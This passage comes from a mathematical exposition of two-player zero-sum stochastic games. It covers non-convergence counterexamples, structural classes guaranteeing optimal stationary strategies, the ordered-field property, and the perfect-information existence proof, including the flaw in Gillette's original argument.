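While play continues, the score rises by $\tfrac12+4\varepsilon$ when Min picks 1 and falls by $\tfrac12-4\varepsilon$ when Min picks 0, unless it is already at its minimum. The score is thus a record of Min's choices, and the stopping probability again depends on the inverse square of that record. Unlike in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, this probability is always below 1.

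The guarantee extends beyond plain averages and discounted sums. Ziliotto considers payoffs $\sum_n\theta_n r_n$, where the weights $\theta_n$ sum to 1 and decrease from stage to stage. Such a payoff is a mixture of plain averages, since

$$\sum_{n\ge1}\theta_n r_n=\sum_{n\ge1}n(\theta_n-\theta_{n+1})\left[\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n r_k\right].$$

If the first weight is small, most of the mixture consists of long averages, so the same strategies are nearly optimal. The weights must also decrease. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, a payoff that puts weight only on odd stages and one that puts weight only on even stages differ by 1, however small the individual weights are.

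### Why the game has to be finite

Mertens and Neyman's argument needs the discounted values to converge with finite total variation as $\lambda$ tends to 0. They do when there are finitely many states and actions, because the list of polynomial conditions is then finite. With infinitely many actions, the values can keep oscillating as $\lambda$ tends to 0, even if rewards and transition probabilities depend continuously on the actions. *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (Vigeral, 2013) constructs such a game with four states and an interval of actions for each player.

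Vigeral starts from a finite game. It has two ordinary states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −1 whatever the players do, and two absorbing states with the same rewards. In an ordinary state each player stays or quits. If one player quits, play moves to the other ordinary state. If both quit, play moves to the absorbing state with the same reward, with probability $p_+$ from the good state and $p_-$ from the bad one, and otherwise remains where it is. As $\lambda$ tends to 0, both players quit with smaller and smaller probability, and the discounted values converge to

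$$\frac{\sqrt{p_+}-\sqrt{p_-}}{\sqrt{p_+}+\sqrt{p_-}}.$$

In the infinite version, each player chooses a number from an interval instead of a probability of quitting, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ depend on the numbers chosen. Vigeral makes the ratio $p_+/p_-$ oscillate between two positive constants as these numbers approach 0. The probabilities of leaving a state also tend to 0, so the transitions remain continuous. As $\lambda$ decreases, the players become more patient and choose numbers closer to 0, so the ratio keeps oscillating, and so does the value. In a finite game, the transition probabilities are linear in each player's mixing probabilities, which rules out such oscillations.

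The $N$-stage values also fail to converge. Vigeral notes that in some such games, Max can guarantee 1 when the number of stages is an even power of 10, and Min can hold Max to −1 when it is an odd power. These games have no uniform value, since a uniform value would imply that the $N$-stage and discounted values converge.

Renault describes a simpler example in which only one player moves at a time. In the first state, which pays 0, Max chooses a number $x$ that is either 0 or one of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Play then moves to the second state with probability $x$, and the payoff is fixed at 0 forever with probability $x^2$. In the second state, which pays 1, Min chooses a number $y$ between 0 and 1/2. Play then returns to the first state with probability $y$, and the payoff is fixed at 1 forever with probability $y^2$.

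For small $\lambda$, Max's ideal choice would be close to $\sqrt\lambda$. When $\lambda = 1/16, 1/256, 1/4096, \dots$, Max can choose $\sqrt\lambda$ exactly, and the discounted values tend to 1/2. When $\lambda = 1/4, 1/64, 1/1024, \dots$, the nearest available numbers are half and twice $\sqrt\lambda$, and no limit point of the values exceeds 4/9. So the discounted values do not converge, even though neither player has to randomise.

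Ziliotto points out that convergence can also fail in a game with finitely many states and actions if the players do not see the state exactly. The existence theorem relies on both players observing the current state at every stage.

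## Recognising games with optimal pure stationary strategies

In the Big Match, the players choose simultaneously, and their choices together determine where play ends up for ever. Several conditions on the rewards and transition probabilities prevent the problems this causes. Some guarantee each player an optimal pure stationary strategy, while others guarantee an optimal stationary strategy that may require randomising. It makes sense to start with the conditions that are easiest to check and give the strongest guarantees.

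### One player choosing at a time

Count the actions in each state. The game has perfect information if

$$|A(s)|=1\quad\text{or}\quad |B(s)|=1\qquad\text{for every } s.$$

Both players then have optimal pure stationary strategies. *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes* (Thuijsman and Raghavan, 1997) credits this theorem to Liggett and Lippman (1969). The rewards can be any numbers and the transitions can be random.

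If every transition probability is also 0 or 1, the game is a deterministic mean-payoff game. In *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games*, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1979) let two players take turns moving a pawn along the edges of a finite directed graph, with a payment attached to each edge. They proved that both players have optimal positional (pure stationary) strategies. Once both players have fixed one edge per position, the pawn eventually returns to an earlier position and then repeats the same cycle forever, so the payoff is the average payment on that cycle. Without the action "wait", the running example is a deterministic game with two cycles. Max can stay in state 1 for an average of 1, or cycle through state 2 for an average of 4.

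The graph has to be finite. Ohlmann (2023), in *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*, notes that the result can fail on infinite graphs, even when each position has very few edges.

### Additive rewards and transitions

Both players may choose in the same state and still have no reason to randomise, provided that their influences simply add up. A game has additive rewards and additive transitions (ARAT) if

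$$r(s,a,b)=r_1(s,a)+r_2(s,b),\qquad p(t\mid s,a,b)=p_1(t\mid s,a)+p_2(t\mid s,b)$$

for all states and actions. To test this, fix a reference action $a_0$ for Max and $b_0$ for Min in each state, and check that

$$r(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b_0)+r(s,a_0,b)-r(s,a_0,b_0)$$

for every $a$ and $b$. Then check the same equation for $p(t\mid s,\cdot,\cdot)$, for each $t$.

Since probabilities sum to 1, the total of $p_1(t\mid s,a)$ over all $t$ must be the same for every $a$. Additive transitions are therefore equivalent to tossing a biased coin at every stage to decide which player's action determines the distribution of the next state.

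Consider the matrix in Shapley's equation for the discounted game. With additive data, its entry for $a$ and $b$ is $F_s(a)+G_s(b)$, where

$$F_s(a)=(1-\beta)r_1(s,a)+\beta\sum_t p_1(t\mid s,a)v(t),$$
$$G_s(b)=(1-\beta)r_2(s,b)+\beta\sum_t p_2(t\mid s,b)v(t).$$

Let $a^*$ maximise $F_s$ and let $b^*$ minimise $G_s$. Then for all $a$ and $b$

$$F_s(a)+G_s(b^*)\ \le\ F_s(a^*)+G_s(b^*)\ \le\ F_s(a^*)+G_s(b),$$

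so $(a^*,b^*)$ is a saddle point. Max can ignore Min's choice, because it adds the same amount to every row, and Min can ignore Max's. Each discounted game thus has optimal pure stationary strategies. Raghavan, Tijs and Vrieze (1985), in *On Stochastic Games with Additive Reward and Transition Structure*, prove that one pair of them is optimal for every $\beta$ close enough to 1, and for the long-run average as well.

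As an example, suppose that Max runs a machine. Running it slowly earns 1 per stage, and running it fast earns 4 but adds 1/2 to the chance of a breakdown. Min can add another 1/2 to that chance by paying Max 1. A breakdown costs one stage without reward, and then the machine works again. If $q$ is the chance of a breakdown, the machine works for a fraction $1/(1+q)$ of the time, which gives these long-run averages:

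| | Min does nothing | Min pays |
|---|---|---|
| **slow** | 1 | 4/3 |
| **fast** | 8/3 | 5/2 |

The entry 5/2 is a saddle point, so Max runs the machine fast and Min pays. If Max ran the machine slowly, Min would do better not to pay. The table is not additive, but only the one-stage data have to be.

Additive transitions without additive rewards do not guarantee optimal pure stationary strategies. In an example by Raghavan and colleagues, there are two states, and each player chooses action 1 or 2. If both choose the same action, the game moves to the state with that number. Otherwise, it moves to either state with probability 1/2. The reward is 0 if both choose 1 and −1 if their choices differ. If both choose 2, the reward is 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The long-run value is $12\sqrt{30}-66$, or about −0.27, from either starting state.

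When a game with rational data has an irrational value, as here, neither player has an optimal pure stationary strategy. If Max had one, Min would have a pure stationary best reply, and the payoff of that pair would be the value. But that payoff solves linear equations whose coefficients are the game's data, so it would be rational.

### One player controlling the transitions

Suppose that only Min's action affects where the game goes next:

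$$p(t\mid s,a,b)=p(t\mid s,b)\qquad\text{for all } s,t,a,b.$$

This is a single-controller game, and the condition with $a$ in place of $b$ makes Max the controller. A game is of this type if the transition probabilities are the same in every row of each state's matrix, or the same in every column of each state's matrix. The other player still affects the rewards, so the game is not an MDP. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games, Practical Motivation and the Orderfield Property for Special Classes*, gives the example of an inspector who travels between sites and a smuggler who tries to be elsewhere. The state is the inspector's current site, which the smuggler's choices do not change.

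Both players have optimal stationary strategies in such games, but these may be mixed. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, describes a game with these rewards:

| | Min moves to state 1 | Min moves to state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1, top** | 3 | 4 |
| **State 1, bottom** | 7 | 0 |
| **State 2, top** | 4 | 1 |
| **State 2, bottom** | 0 | 5 |

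If Min tosses a fair coin in both states, the expected payoff is 3.5 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2, whatever Max does. The game spends half its time in each state, so the long-run average is 3. Max can guarantee 3 by playing top in state 1 and tossing a fair coin in state 2. The average payoff is then 3 if Min stays in state 1, $(1+5)/2=3$ if Min stays in state 2, and $(4+2)/2=3$ if Min alternates between them. No pure stationary strategy of Max guarantees more than 2.

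In a switching-control game, the controller may differ from state to state. The states split into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ with

$$p(t\mid s,a,b)=\begin{cases}p(t\mid s,a) & \text{if } s\in S_1,\\ p(t\mid s,b) & \text{if } s\in S_2.\end{cases}$$

Vrieze gives the example of a country with two political parties, where each party's chance of winning the next presidency depends only on how the current president performs. Filar (1981) proved in *Ordered Field Property for Stochastic Games* that both players have optimal stationary strategies in these games too.

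The running example becomes a switching-control game if Min has to guess what Max will do in state 1. Staying gives a payoff of 4 if Min guesses that Max will go, and 0 otherwise. Going gives 12 if Min guesses that Max will stay, and 0 otherwise. State 2 is unchanged. Max then controls the transitions from state 1 and Min controls those from state 2, and the value is 7/3. In state 1, it is optimal for Max to stay with probability 3/4 and for Min to guess "go" with probability 7/12. In state 2, it is optimal for Min to wait.

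Filar's proof shows where the number 3/4 comes from. In a state that Max controls, the discounted matrix has entries $(1-\beta)r(s,a,b)+\beta c(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the expected value of the next state. Max has an optimal mixed action that earns the same against every column of some square submatrix. The term $\beta c(a)$ is the same in every column, so Max's probabilities must equalise the expected rewards across the columns of that submatrix. Here that means $4x=12(1-x)$, where $x$ is the probability of staying, so $x=3/4$. The controller's probabilities can therefore come from a finite list that does not depend on $\beta$. In Raghavan's game, Min's fair coins equalise the rewards of the two rows in the same way.

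### Transitions that do not depend on the state

Another class has the same actions in every state, transitions that depend only on the actions, and rewards that split into a part for the state and a part for the actions:

$$p(t\mid s,a,b)=p(t\mid a,b),\qquad r(s,a,b)=r_1(s)+r_2(a,b).$$

These are SER-SIT games, for "separable rewards" and "state-independent transitions". Vrieze shows that the whole game reduces to the single matrix game with entries

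$$r_2(a,b)+\sum_t p(t\mid a,b)\,r_1(t).$$

The value of this matrix game is the long-run value from every state, and a player plays optimally by using an optimal mixed action of the matrix at every stage. Each choice is credited with the reward of the state it leads to, and later states do not affect the choice.

Suppose, for instance, that state 1 pays 1, state 2 pays 0, and the next state is 1 if the players' actions match and 2 if they differ. The matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so both players choose each of their two actions with probability 1/2, and the value is 1/2. This game has additive rewards but not additive transitions, so additive rewards alone do not make randomising unnecessary either.

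### Irreducible games and matching pennies

A game is irreducible if the system can get from any state to any other whatever stationary strategies the players use. Writing $P_{fg}$ for the transition matrix of a pair of pure stationary strategies, the condition is

$$\text{for all } f,g,s,t\ \text{ there is an } n \text{ with } P_{fg}^{\,n}(s,t)>0 .$$

Checking pure strategies is enough, because randomising can only add possible transitions. There is also no need to list all the pairs. For each state $t$:

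1. Let $C$ be the set of all states except $t$.
2. Remove from $C$ every state in which no pair of actions keeps the system inside $C$ for certain.
3. Repeat step 2 until $C$ stops shrinking.

If some states remain in $C$, the players can together keep the system in those states and never reach $t$, so the game is not irreducible. If $C$ ends up empty for every $t$, the game is irreducible. If $C$ ends up empty for at least one $t$, the game is unichain, since every pair of strategies leads to that $t$. In the running example, $C$ ends up empty for $t=1$, but for $t=2$ it still contains state 1, where Max can stay, so the game is unichain but not irreducible.

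A game can also be unichain without having a state that every pair of strategies reaches. No fast general test is known for that case, even with one player, when the game is an MDP. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) reports a proof by Tsitsiklis (2007) that deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard.

Vrieze proves that both players have optimal stationary strategies in every unichain game, and so in every irreducible one. Repeated matching pennies shows that these strategies need not be pure. The game has only one state, so it is irreducible. At every stage each player picks heads or tails, and Max receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Both players can secure an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, but if Max always plays heads, Min can hold Max's average to 0 by always playing tails.

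Memory does not help a player who never randomises. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2001), in *Stationary Strategies in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that in any finite game Max has a pure stationary strategy that guarantees at least as much, from every starting state, as any pure strategy with memory. If Max uses a pure strategy, Min can work out each action from the history and respond to it, so the proof compares the game with one in which Max moves first and Min sees the move. That game has perfect information, so Max has an optimal pure stationary strategy in it.

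### When rational data give a rational value

A class of games has the ordered-field property if every game in it with rational rewards and transition probabilities has a rational value and at least one pair of rational optimal strategies. The general definition allows any ordered field in place of the rationals, hence the name. For a game in such a class, it may be possible to compute an exact solution with finitely many arithmetic operations.

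Perfect-information and additive games have the property because their optimal strategies are pure. In general, the difficulty is that Shapley's equation multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. If Max plays $a$ with probability $x(a)$ in state $s$, the expected value of the next state is

$$\sum_a x(a)\sum_t p(t\mid s,a,b)\,v(t).$$

If Min controls the transitions, $p$ does not depend on $a$. Because the probabilities $x(a)$ sum to 1, the product then disappears and Max's conditions are linear. Parthasarathy and Raghavan (1981), in *An orderfield property for stochastic games when one player controls transition probabilities*, established the orderfield property for single-controller games, and Filar extended it to switching control. SER-SIT games have it because matrix games do.

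Irreducible games do not always have optimal pure stationary strategies. *The Complexity of Ergodic Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) gives an irreducible game with rational data and value $\sqrt3$. In one of its states, both players play optimally by choosing their first action with probability $4-2\sqrt3$.

Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues (2017) prove in *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* that, even without any structural condition, a game with algebraic data has an algebraic value, meaning a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) shows that every real algebraic number is the value of some game with rational data. If the number is a root of an irreducible polynomial of degree $m$ with rational coefficients, the game needs only one non-absorbing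 state and $m$ actions per player. These games even have optimal stationary strategies, since every pair of actions has a positive chance of ending in an absorbing state.

A small game of this kind has value $\sqrt2$. Nothing is paid until the payoff becomes fixed for ever:

| | Min's action 1 | Min's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Max's action 1** | fixed at 2, with probability 1/2 | fixed at 1, with probability 1/2 |
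| **Max's action 2** | fixed at 1, with probability 1 | fixed at 2, with probability 1/2 |

If Max plays action 1 with probability $x$ at every stage, the long-run payoff is $2/(2-x)$ against Min's action 1 and $2-x$ against action 2. These payoffs are equal when $(2-x)^2=2$, so Max can guarantee $\sqrt2$ by playing action 1 with probability $2-\sqrt2$. Min can hold Max to the same amount by playing action 1 with probability $\sqrt2-1$.

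### Using the tests

| Class | What to check | Optimal strategies | Rational value from rational data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | At most one player has a choice in each state | Pure stationary | Always |
| Additive (ARAT) | Rewards and transitions are sums of a part for each player | Pure stationary | Always |
| Single controller | The same player's action fixes the transitions in every state | Stationary, perhaps mixed | Always |
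| Switching control | One player's action fixes the transitions in each state | Stationary, perhaps mixed | Always |
| SER-SIT | Transitions ignore the state; rewards split into state and action parts | Stationary, perhaps mixed, the same in every state | Always |
| Irreducible or unichain | Every stationary pair gives one recurrent class | Stationary, perhaps mixed | Not always |

Thuijsman and Raghavan note that every perfect-information game is both an additive game and a switching-control game. A game in which each state either has a single decision-maker or is additive is therefore additive as a whole, and it has pure optimal strategies.

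The Big Match has no optimal pure stationary strategies for both players, so it fails every test. Only Max can stop the game, but when Max stops, Min's action determines which absorbing state comes next. The transitions therefore depend on both players' actions, so Max is not the controller.

A game can fail the tests for purity and still have optimal pure stationary strategies. One example is a game with one state, where the rewards are 1 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 5 in the bottom row. Both players have a choice and the rewards are not additive, but the 1 is a saddle point, so always playing its row and column is optimal. For a small game, checking the tables of long-run averages for a common saddle point shows whether optimal pure stationary strategies exist.

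The most common mistake is to assume that a game has perfect information because the players move in turn. Suppose Max writes down a choice and Min then chooses without seeing it. Only one player acts at a time, but Min does not know the full state, which includes what Max wrote. The correct model is a single state in which both players choose simultaneously. Letting Min see Max's choice gives a different game, usually with a different value.

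An example by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze shows how large the difference can be. In state 1, Max picks top or bottom and Min picks left or right. The reward is 5 for top and left, 4 for top and right, 0 for bottom and left, and 6 for bottom and right. The game moves to state 2 after top and right, and otherwise stays in state 1. In state 2, only Max has a choice, which is to receive 0 and return to state 1 or receive 1 and stay in state 2.

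If Min sees Max's choice, Max can do no better than play top and return from state 2 each time. Min answers with right, the rewards alternate between 4 and 0, and the average is 2. If the choices are simultaneous, Max can play top with probability 3/5 and still return from state 2. Max then earns 3 per stage if Min plays left. If Min plays right, Max earns 4.8 per stage in state 1 and spends 5/8 of the time there, which again gives an average of 3. Min can hold Max to 3 by choosing left or right with equal probability, so the value is 3 instead of 2.

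## Proof for games in which one player moves at a time

The standard proof that perfect-information games have optimal pure stationary strategies starts with the discounted game. It shows that one pair of strategies stays optimal as the discount factor approaches 1, and then that this pair is also optimal for the long-run average against every strategy the opponent could use. The first published proof contained an error in the step from discounted payoffs to averages.

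### One pair for all discount factors near 1

For each discount factor $\beta<1$, Shapley's equation gives a pair of pure stationary strategies that is optimal in the discounted game. But the pair may depend on $\beta$, as it does in the running example, where an impatient Min prefers "back" to "wait".

A finite game has only finitely many pairs of pure stationary strategies, so if we pick an optimal pair for each discount factor in a sequence increasing to 1, some pair $(f^*,g^*)$ must come up infinitely often. We claim that this pair is optimal for every $\beta$ close enough to 1, including those not in the sequence.

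Let $\gamma_\beta(f,g)$ be the vector of discounted payoffs from the various starting states when the players use $f$ and $g$. As in the one-player case, each entry is a ratio of two polynomials in $\beta$. Against a fixed stationary strategy some pure stationary reply is best, so the pair $(f^*,g^*)$ is optimal at $\beta$ exactly when

$$\gamma_\beta(f,g^*)\ \le\ \gamma_\beta(f^*,g^*)\ \le\ \gamma_\beta(f^*,g)$$

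in every state, for all pure stationary $f$ and $g$. This is a finite list of inequalities between rational functions, which cross only finitely often, so each inequality is either true throughout some interval up to 1 or false throughout it. Each inequality holds at infinitely many factors in the sequence, and these tend to 1, so it holds for all $\beta$ from some $\beta_0$ up to 1.

Avrachenkov, Cottatellucci and Maggi (2010), in *Algorithms for uniform optimal strategies in two-player zero-sum stochastic games*, make this comparison algebraically. A ratio of polynomials in $\lambda=1-\beta$ is positive for all small $\lambda>0$ exactly when the lowest-order nonzero coefficients of its numerator and denominator have the same sign, so we can compare two strategies near $\beta=1$ without finding $\beta_0$. They also show that a pair of strategies is optimal for all $\beta$ near 1 if neither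 player can gain, in this sense, by changing the action in a single state.

The running example has four pairs, with these discounted payoffs:

| | State 1, back | State 1, wait | State 2, back | State 2, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **stay** | $1$ | $1$ | $\beta$ | $1$ |
| **go** | $\dfrac{8}{1+\beta}$ | $\dfrac{16-6\beta}{2+\beta}$ | $\dfrac{8\beta}{1+\beta}$ | $\dfrac{2+8\beta}{2+\beta}$ |

To test "go" and "wait", write $v_\beta(1)$ and $v_\beta(2)$ for their payoffs from the two states. In state 1, going is better for Max than staying once and then returning to the strategy, by

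$$v_\beta(1)-\big[(1-\beta)+\beta v_\beta(1)\big]=\frac{7(1-\beta)(2-\beta)}{2+\beta},$$

which is positive for every $\beta<1$. In state 2, going back immediately would cost Min

$$\beta v_\beta(1)-v_\beta(2)=\frac{2(1-\beta)(3\beta-1)}{2+\beta}$$

more than waiting. This is negative below $\beta=1/3$, zero at $1/3$ and positive above it. The pair is therefore optimal from $\beta_0=1/3$ upwards. In terms of $\lambda$, the two differences are $7\lambda(1+\lambda)/(3-\lambda)$ and $2\lambda(2-3\lambda)/(3-\lambda)$, and the leading coefficients alone (7 over 3, and 4 over 3) show that both are positive near $\lambda=0$.

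For a general game, it is possible to say in advance how close to 1 is close enough. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, take a game with $n$ states whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators of size at most $M$. They show that any pure stationary strategy that is optimal in the discounted game is also optimal for the average if

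$$1-\beta\ \le\ \frac{1}{(n!)^2\,2^{2n+3}\,M^{2n^2}} .$$

Once denominators are cleared, comparing two payoffs means finding the sign of a polynomial in $1-\beta$ with integer coefficients. The nonzero coefficient of lowest degree has absolute value at least 1, so its term outweighs the others once $1-\beta$ is small compared with the reciprocal of the largest coefficient. The bound has to hold for the worst game of a given size, so it is much stricter than necessary for most others. In the running example, $n=2$ and $M=8$, so the bound requires $1-\beta\le 2^{-33}$, or about one ten-billionth, although $1-\beta\le 2/3$ would be enough.

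### From the discounted payoff to the average

For $\beta\ge\beta_0$, let $v_\beta$ be the value of the discounted game, which equals the discounted payoff of $(f^*,g^*)$. Its entries are bounded rational functions of $\beta$, so $v_\beta$ converges to a limit $v$ as $\beta$ tends to 1. A formula of Blackwell's, which Raghavan quotes, implies that for a fixed stationary pair the discounted payoff differs from the average payoff by at most a constant times $1-\beta$. So $v$ is the average payoff of $(f^*,g^*)$.

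It remains to show that neither player can do better by switching to another strategy, even one with unlimited memory. If Max plays $f^*$, Min faces an MDP in which $g^*$ is optimal for every $\beta\ge\beta_0$. So $g^*$ is Blackwell-optimal in that MDP, and therefore also optimal for the average payoff, which means no strategy of Min can lower the payoff below $v(s)$. By the same argument with the players exchanged, no strategy of Max can raise the payoff above $v(s)$ against $g^*$. So $v$ is the value, and both strategies are optimal from every starting state.

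The theorem about MDPs carries most of the weight here, but in this setting it takes only a few lines to prove what it supplies. For every $\beta\ge\beta_0$, every state $s$ and every action $b$ of Min,

$$(1-\beta)\,r(s,f^*(s),b)+\beta\sum_t p(t\mid s,f^*(s),b)\,v_\beta(t)\ \ge\ v_\beta(s).$$

In Max's states the two sides are equal, because $f^*$ picks an action that attains the maximum. In Min's states, $v_\beta(s)$ is the smallest value that the left-hand side takes for any $b$. Now let $\beta$ tend to 1. The reward drops out, leaving

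$$\sum_t p(t\mid s,f^*(s),b)\,v(t)\ \ge\ v(s).$$

So whatever Min does, the expected value of $v$ at the current state never falls below $v(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the starting state. This controls Max's position but says nothing about the rewards Max collects. For those, return to the earlier inequality with a fixed $\beta<1$, apply it at each of the first $N$ stages, take expectations and add up. Most of the terms in $v_\beta$ cancel, and dividing by $N(1-\beta)$ gives

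$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N r_n\right]\ \ge\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb{E}\big[v_\beta(s_{n+1})\big]-\frac{K}{N(1-\beta)},$$

where $K$ is the difference between the largest and the smallest reward in the game. If $\delta_\beta$ is the largest difference between $v_\beta$ and $v$ in any state, the right-hand side is at least

$$v(s_1)-\delta_\beta-\frac{K}{N(1-\beta)} .$$

For fixed $\beta$, the last term vanishes as $N$ goes to infinity, so the lower limit of Max's average is at least $v(s_1)-\delta_\beta$. This holds for every $\beta\ge\beta_0$, and $\delta_\beta$ tends to 0, so the lower limit is at least $v(s_1)$.

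The order of the two limits matters. Letting $\beta$ tend to 1 first, with $N$ fixed, would make the last term blow up.

In the running example, the calculation gives a bound for every number of stages. Suppose that Max always goes. The smaller of the two discounted values is $v_\beta(2)$, and the values differ by $14(1-\beta)/(2+\beta)$. Using this difference in place of the cruder $K$, the expected average over $N$ stages is at least

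$$\frac{2+8\beta}{2+\beta}-\frac{14}{(2+\beta)N}$$

against every strategy of Min. At $\beta=0.9$, this is about $3.17-4.83/N$. Here $\beta$ can tend to 1 even with $N$ fixed, because the two states have the same long-run value, and the bound becomes $10/3-14/(3N)$. Over 1,000 stages, Min cannot hold the expected average below 3.328, even by watching everything that happens.

A pair that is optimal for all $\beta$ near 1 is thus optimal for the average payoff, but the converse fails. If Max always stays, both of Min's actions give an average of 1. But from state 2, "back" gives a discounted payoff of $\beta$ and "wait" gives 1, so only "back" is optimal for Min in the discounted problem.

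### The gap in Gillette's proof

Gillette stated the theorem in 1957. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, report that Gillette's proof relied on a variant of a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, and that Liggett and Lippman (1969) found the variant to be false. Hardy and Littlewood's actual theorem is that if the rewards are bounded and their discounted payoff converges as $\beta$ tends to 1, then their averages over $N$ stages converge to the same number. Sznajder and Filar (1992), in *Some comments on a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood*, reconstructed a proof because the result, though often used in this field, was hard to find in the form people apply.

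Convergence of the discounted payoff is a real condition. A stationary pair satisfies it, but an opponent with memory can produce rewards that do not. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, set out what remains true without it:

$$\liminf(\text{average})\le\liminf(\text{discounted})\le\limsup(\text{discounted})\le\limsup(\text{average}).$$

Here the averages run over $N$ stages with $N\to\infty$, and the discounted payoffs have $\beta\to1$.

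These inequalities are enough for one of the players. Every strategy of Max has a discounted payoff of at most $v_\beta(s)$ against $g^*$, so the lower limit of the discounted payoffs is at most $v(s)$. The lower limit of the averages is no larger than that of the discounted payoffs, so $g^*$ holds Max to at most $v(s)$.

These inequalities do not give the bound needed for $f^*$. Against every strategy of Min, $f^*$ guarantees Max a discounted payoff of at least $v_\beta(s)$, but the averages could still repeatedly fall below the discounted payoffs, and Max's payoff is the lower limit of the averages.

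Bishop and colleagues give a sequence of rewards that does this. Number the stages from 0. The reward is 0 from stage $k!$ up to the stage before $2k!$, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, and it is 1 at all other stages. Just before stage $2k!$, for large $k$, about half of all the rewards so far have been 0, so the average keeps returning to about $1/2$. The discounted payoff is less sensitive. A block of zeros lowers it by

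$$\beta^{k!}-\beta^{2k!}=x-x^2\le\tfrac14,\qquad\text{where } x=\beta^{k!}.$$

The blocks are so far apart that, for $\beta$ near 1, at most one of them has much effect on the discounted payoff at a time. The lower limit of the discounted payoffs is therefore $3/4$, while that of the averages is $1/2$. A single player who chooses a reward of 0 or 1 at each stage can produce this sequence, so the two lower limits can differ even in a finite model with bounded rewards.

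This cannot happen in the game because $f^*$ gives Max a guarantee from every stage onwards. In the sequence above, the rewards from stage $k!$ onwards have a discounted payoff of almost 0 when the discount factor $\beta$ is near 1 but its horizon, $1/(1-\beta)$, is still much shorter than $k!$. Under $f^*$, by contrast, the expected discounted payoff from the current state onwards is at least $v_\beta$ at that state, and the expected value of $v$ there has not fallen. The direct proof above uses this information when it adds up an inequality for each stage, whereas an argument based only on the discounted payoff from the starting state does not.

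Liggett and Lippman repaired the proof with Blackwell-optimal strategies and, according to Gimbert and Kelmendi, a uniform boundedness result by Brown. Neyman uses the same combination in his argument for MDPs.

### Where the proof uses finiteness

The proof needs finitely many states for the rational functions and for $\delta_\beta$, which is a maximum over states. With infinitely many states, the link between discounting and averaging can fail even when neither player has a choice. Bishop and colleagues line up states $0,1,2,\dots$ so that state $n$ pays the $n$-th reward of a given sequence and then moves to state $n+1$. For the sequence above, the lower limits from state 0 are $1/2$ for the average payoff and $3/4$ for the discounted payoff. If the rewards are instead alternating blocks of zeros and ones with lengths $1!,2!,3!$ and so on, the discounted payoff swings between values close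 to 0 and close to 1 as $\beta$ approaches 1, so it has no limit $v$.

When the action sets are finite, there are finitely many pairs of pure stationary strategies. Bishop and colleagues cite Feinberg's result that, with one player, finitely many states and any set of actions, the optimal discounted value still converges to the optimal average. However, an example of Dynkin and Yushkevich shows that good stationary strategies may not exist in this case. With two players, even the convergence can fail, as in Renault's game, where Max and Min take turns choosing from infinite sets and the discounted values oscillate.

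Perfect information enters only at the start, where it makes the optimal strategies of the discounted games pure. The rest of the proof therefore works just as well for additive games. It does not work for single-controller games, even though these have finitely many states and actions. In Raghavan's example, where Min's choice decides the next state, Max's only optimal stationary strategy in the discounted game plays top in state 1 with probability

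$$\frac{7+\beta}{8}.$$

This probability is different for every $\beta$, so no strategy of Max is optimal for two discount factors, let alone for all those near 1. As $\beta$ tends to 1, Max's optimal strategies converge to always playing top in state 1, which is optimal for the average payoff in this game. In the Big Match, however, Max's optimal strategies converge to never stopping, which guarantees Max nothing. A limit of discounted-optimal strategies therefore needs its own proof of optimality for the average payoff, unless the sequence is eventually constant.

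### A shorter argument that fails

Several authors have looked for a proof that avoids discounting. *On Non-Cooperative Perfect Information Semi-Markov Games* (2022) calls Liggett and Lippman's proof complex and proposes one that relies only on Derman's theorem that a one-player problem has a pure optimal strategy. Bakshi and Sinha have the same aim for stochastic games. Their argument is worth checking because it is short and its conclusion is true.

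For a fixed starting state $s$, the average payoffs form a matrix with one row for each pure stationary strategy of Max and one column for each of Min's. By a lemma of Shapley's, if every $2\times2$ submatrix has a saddle point, so does the whole matrix. A $2\times2$ matrix lacks a saddle point only when both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other. Bakshi and Sinha aim to show that no $2\times2$ submatrix of the payoff matrix has this form.

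Let $S_1$ be the states where Max may have a choice and $S_2$ the others. The average payoff is

$$\gamma_s(f,g)=\sum_{t\in S_1}Q(s,t)\,r(t,f)+\sum_{t\in S_2}Q(s,t)\,r(t,g),$$

where $Q(s,t)$ is the long-run fraction of time spent in $t$. This is correct. The proof then treats $Q(s,t)$ as a function of $f$ alone in the first sum and of $g$ alone in the second. If that were right, the payoff would be a number depending on Max's strategy plus a number depending on Min's, the two diagonals of every $2\times2$ submatrix would have the same sum, and the conclusion would follow.

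But the fraction of time spent in a state generally depends on both players. In the running example, if Max goes, the system spends half its time in state 1 when Min plays "back" and a third of its time there when Min plays "wait". Max's state therefore contributes $8/2=4$ in the first case and $8/3$ in the second, although Max plays the same way in both. The two diagonals of the table of averages have different sums, $1+10/3$ and $1+4$.

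That table still has a saddle point, so one might hope to prove the claim about $2\times2$ submatrices in some other way. A small game shows that the claim itself is false. Max picks L or R. Min sees the choice and then fixes the payoff at 1 for ever or at 0 for ever. Min has two actions after each choice and so has four pure stationary strategies:

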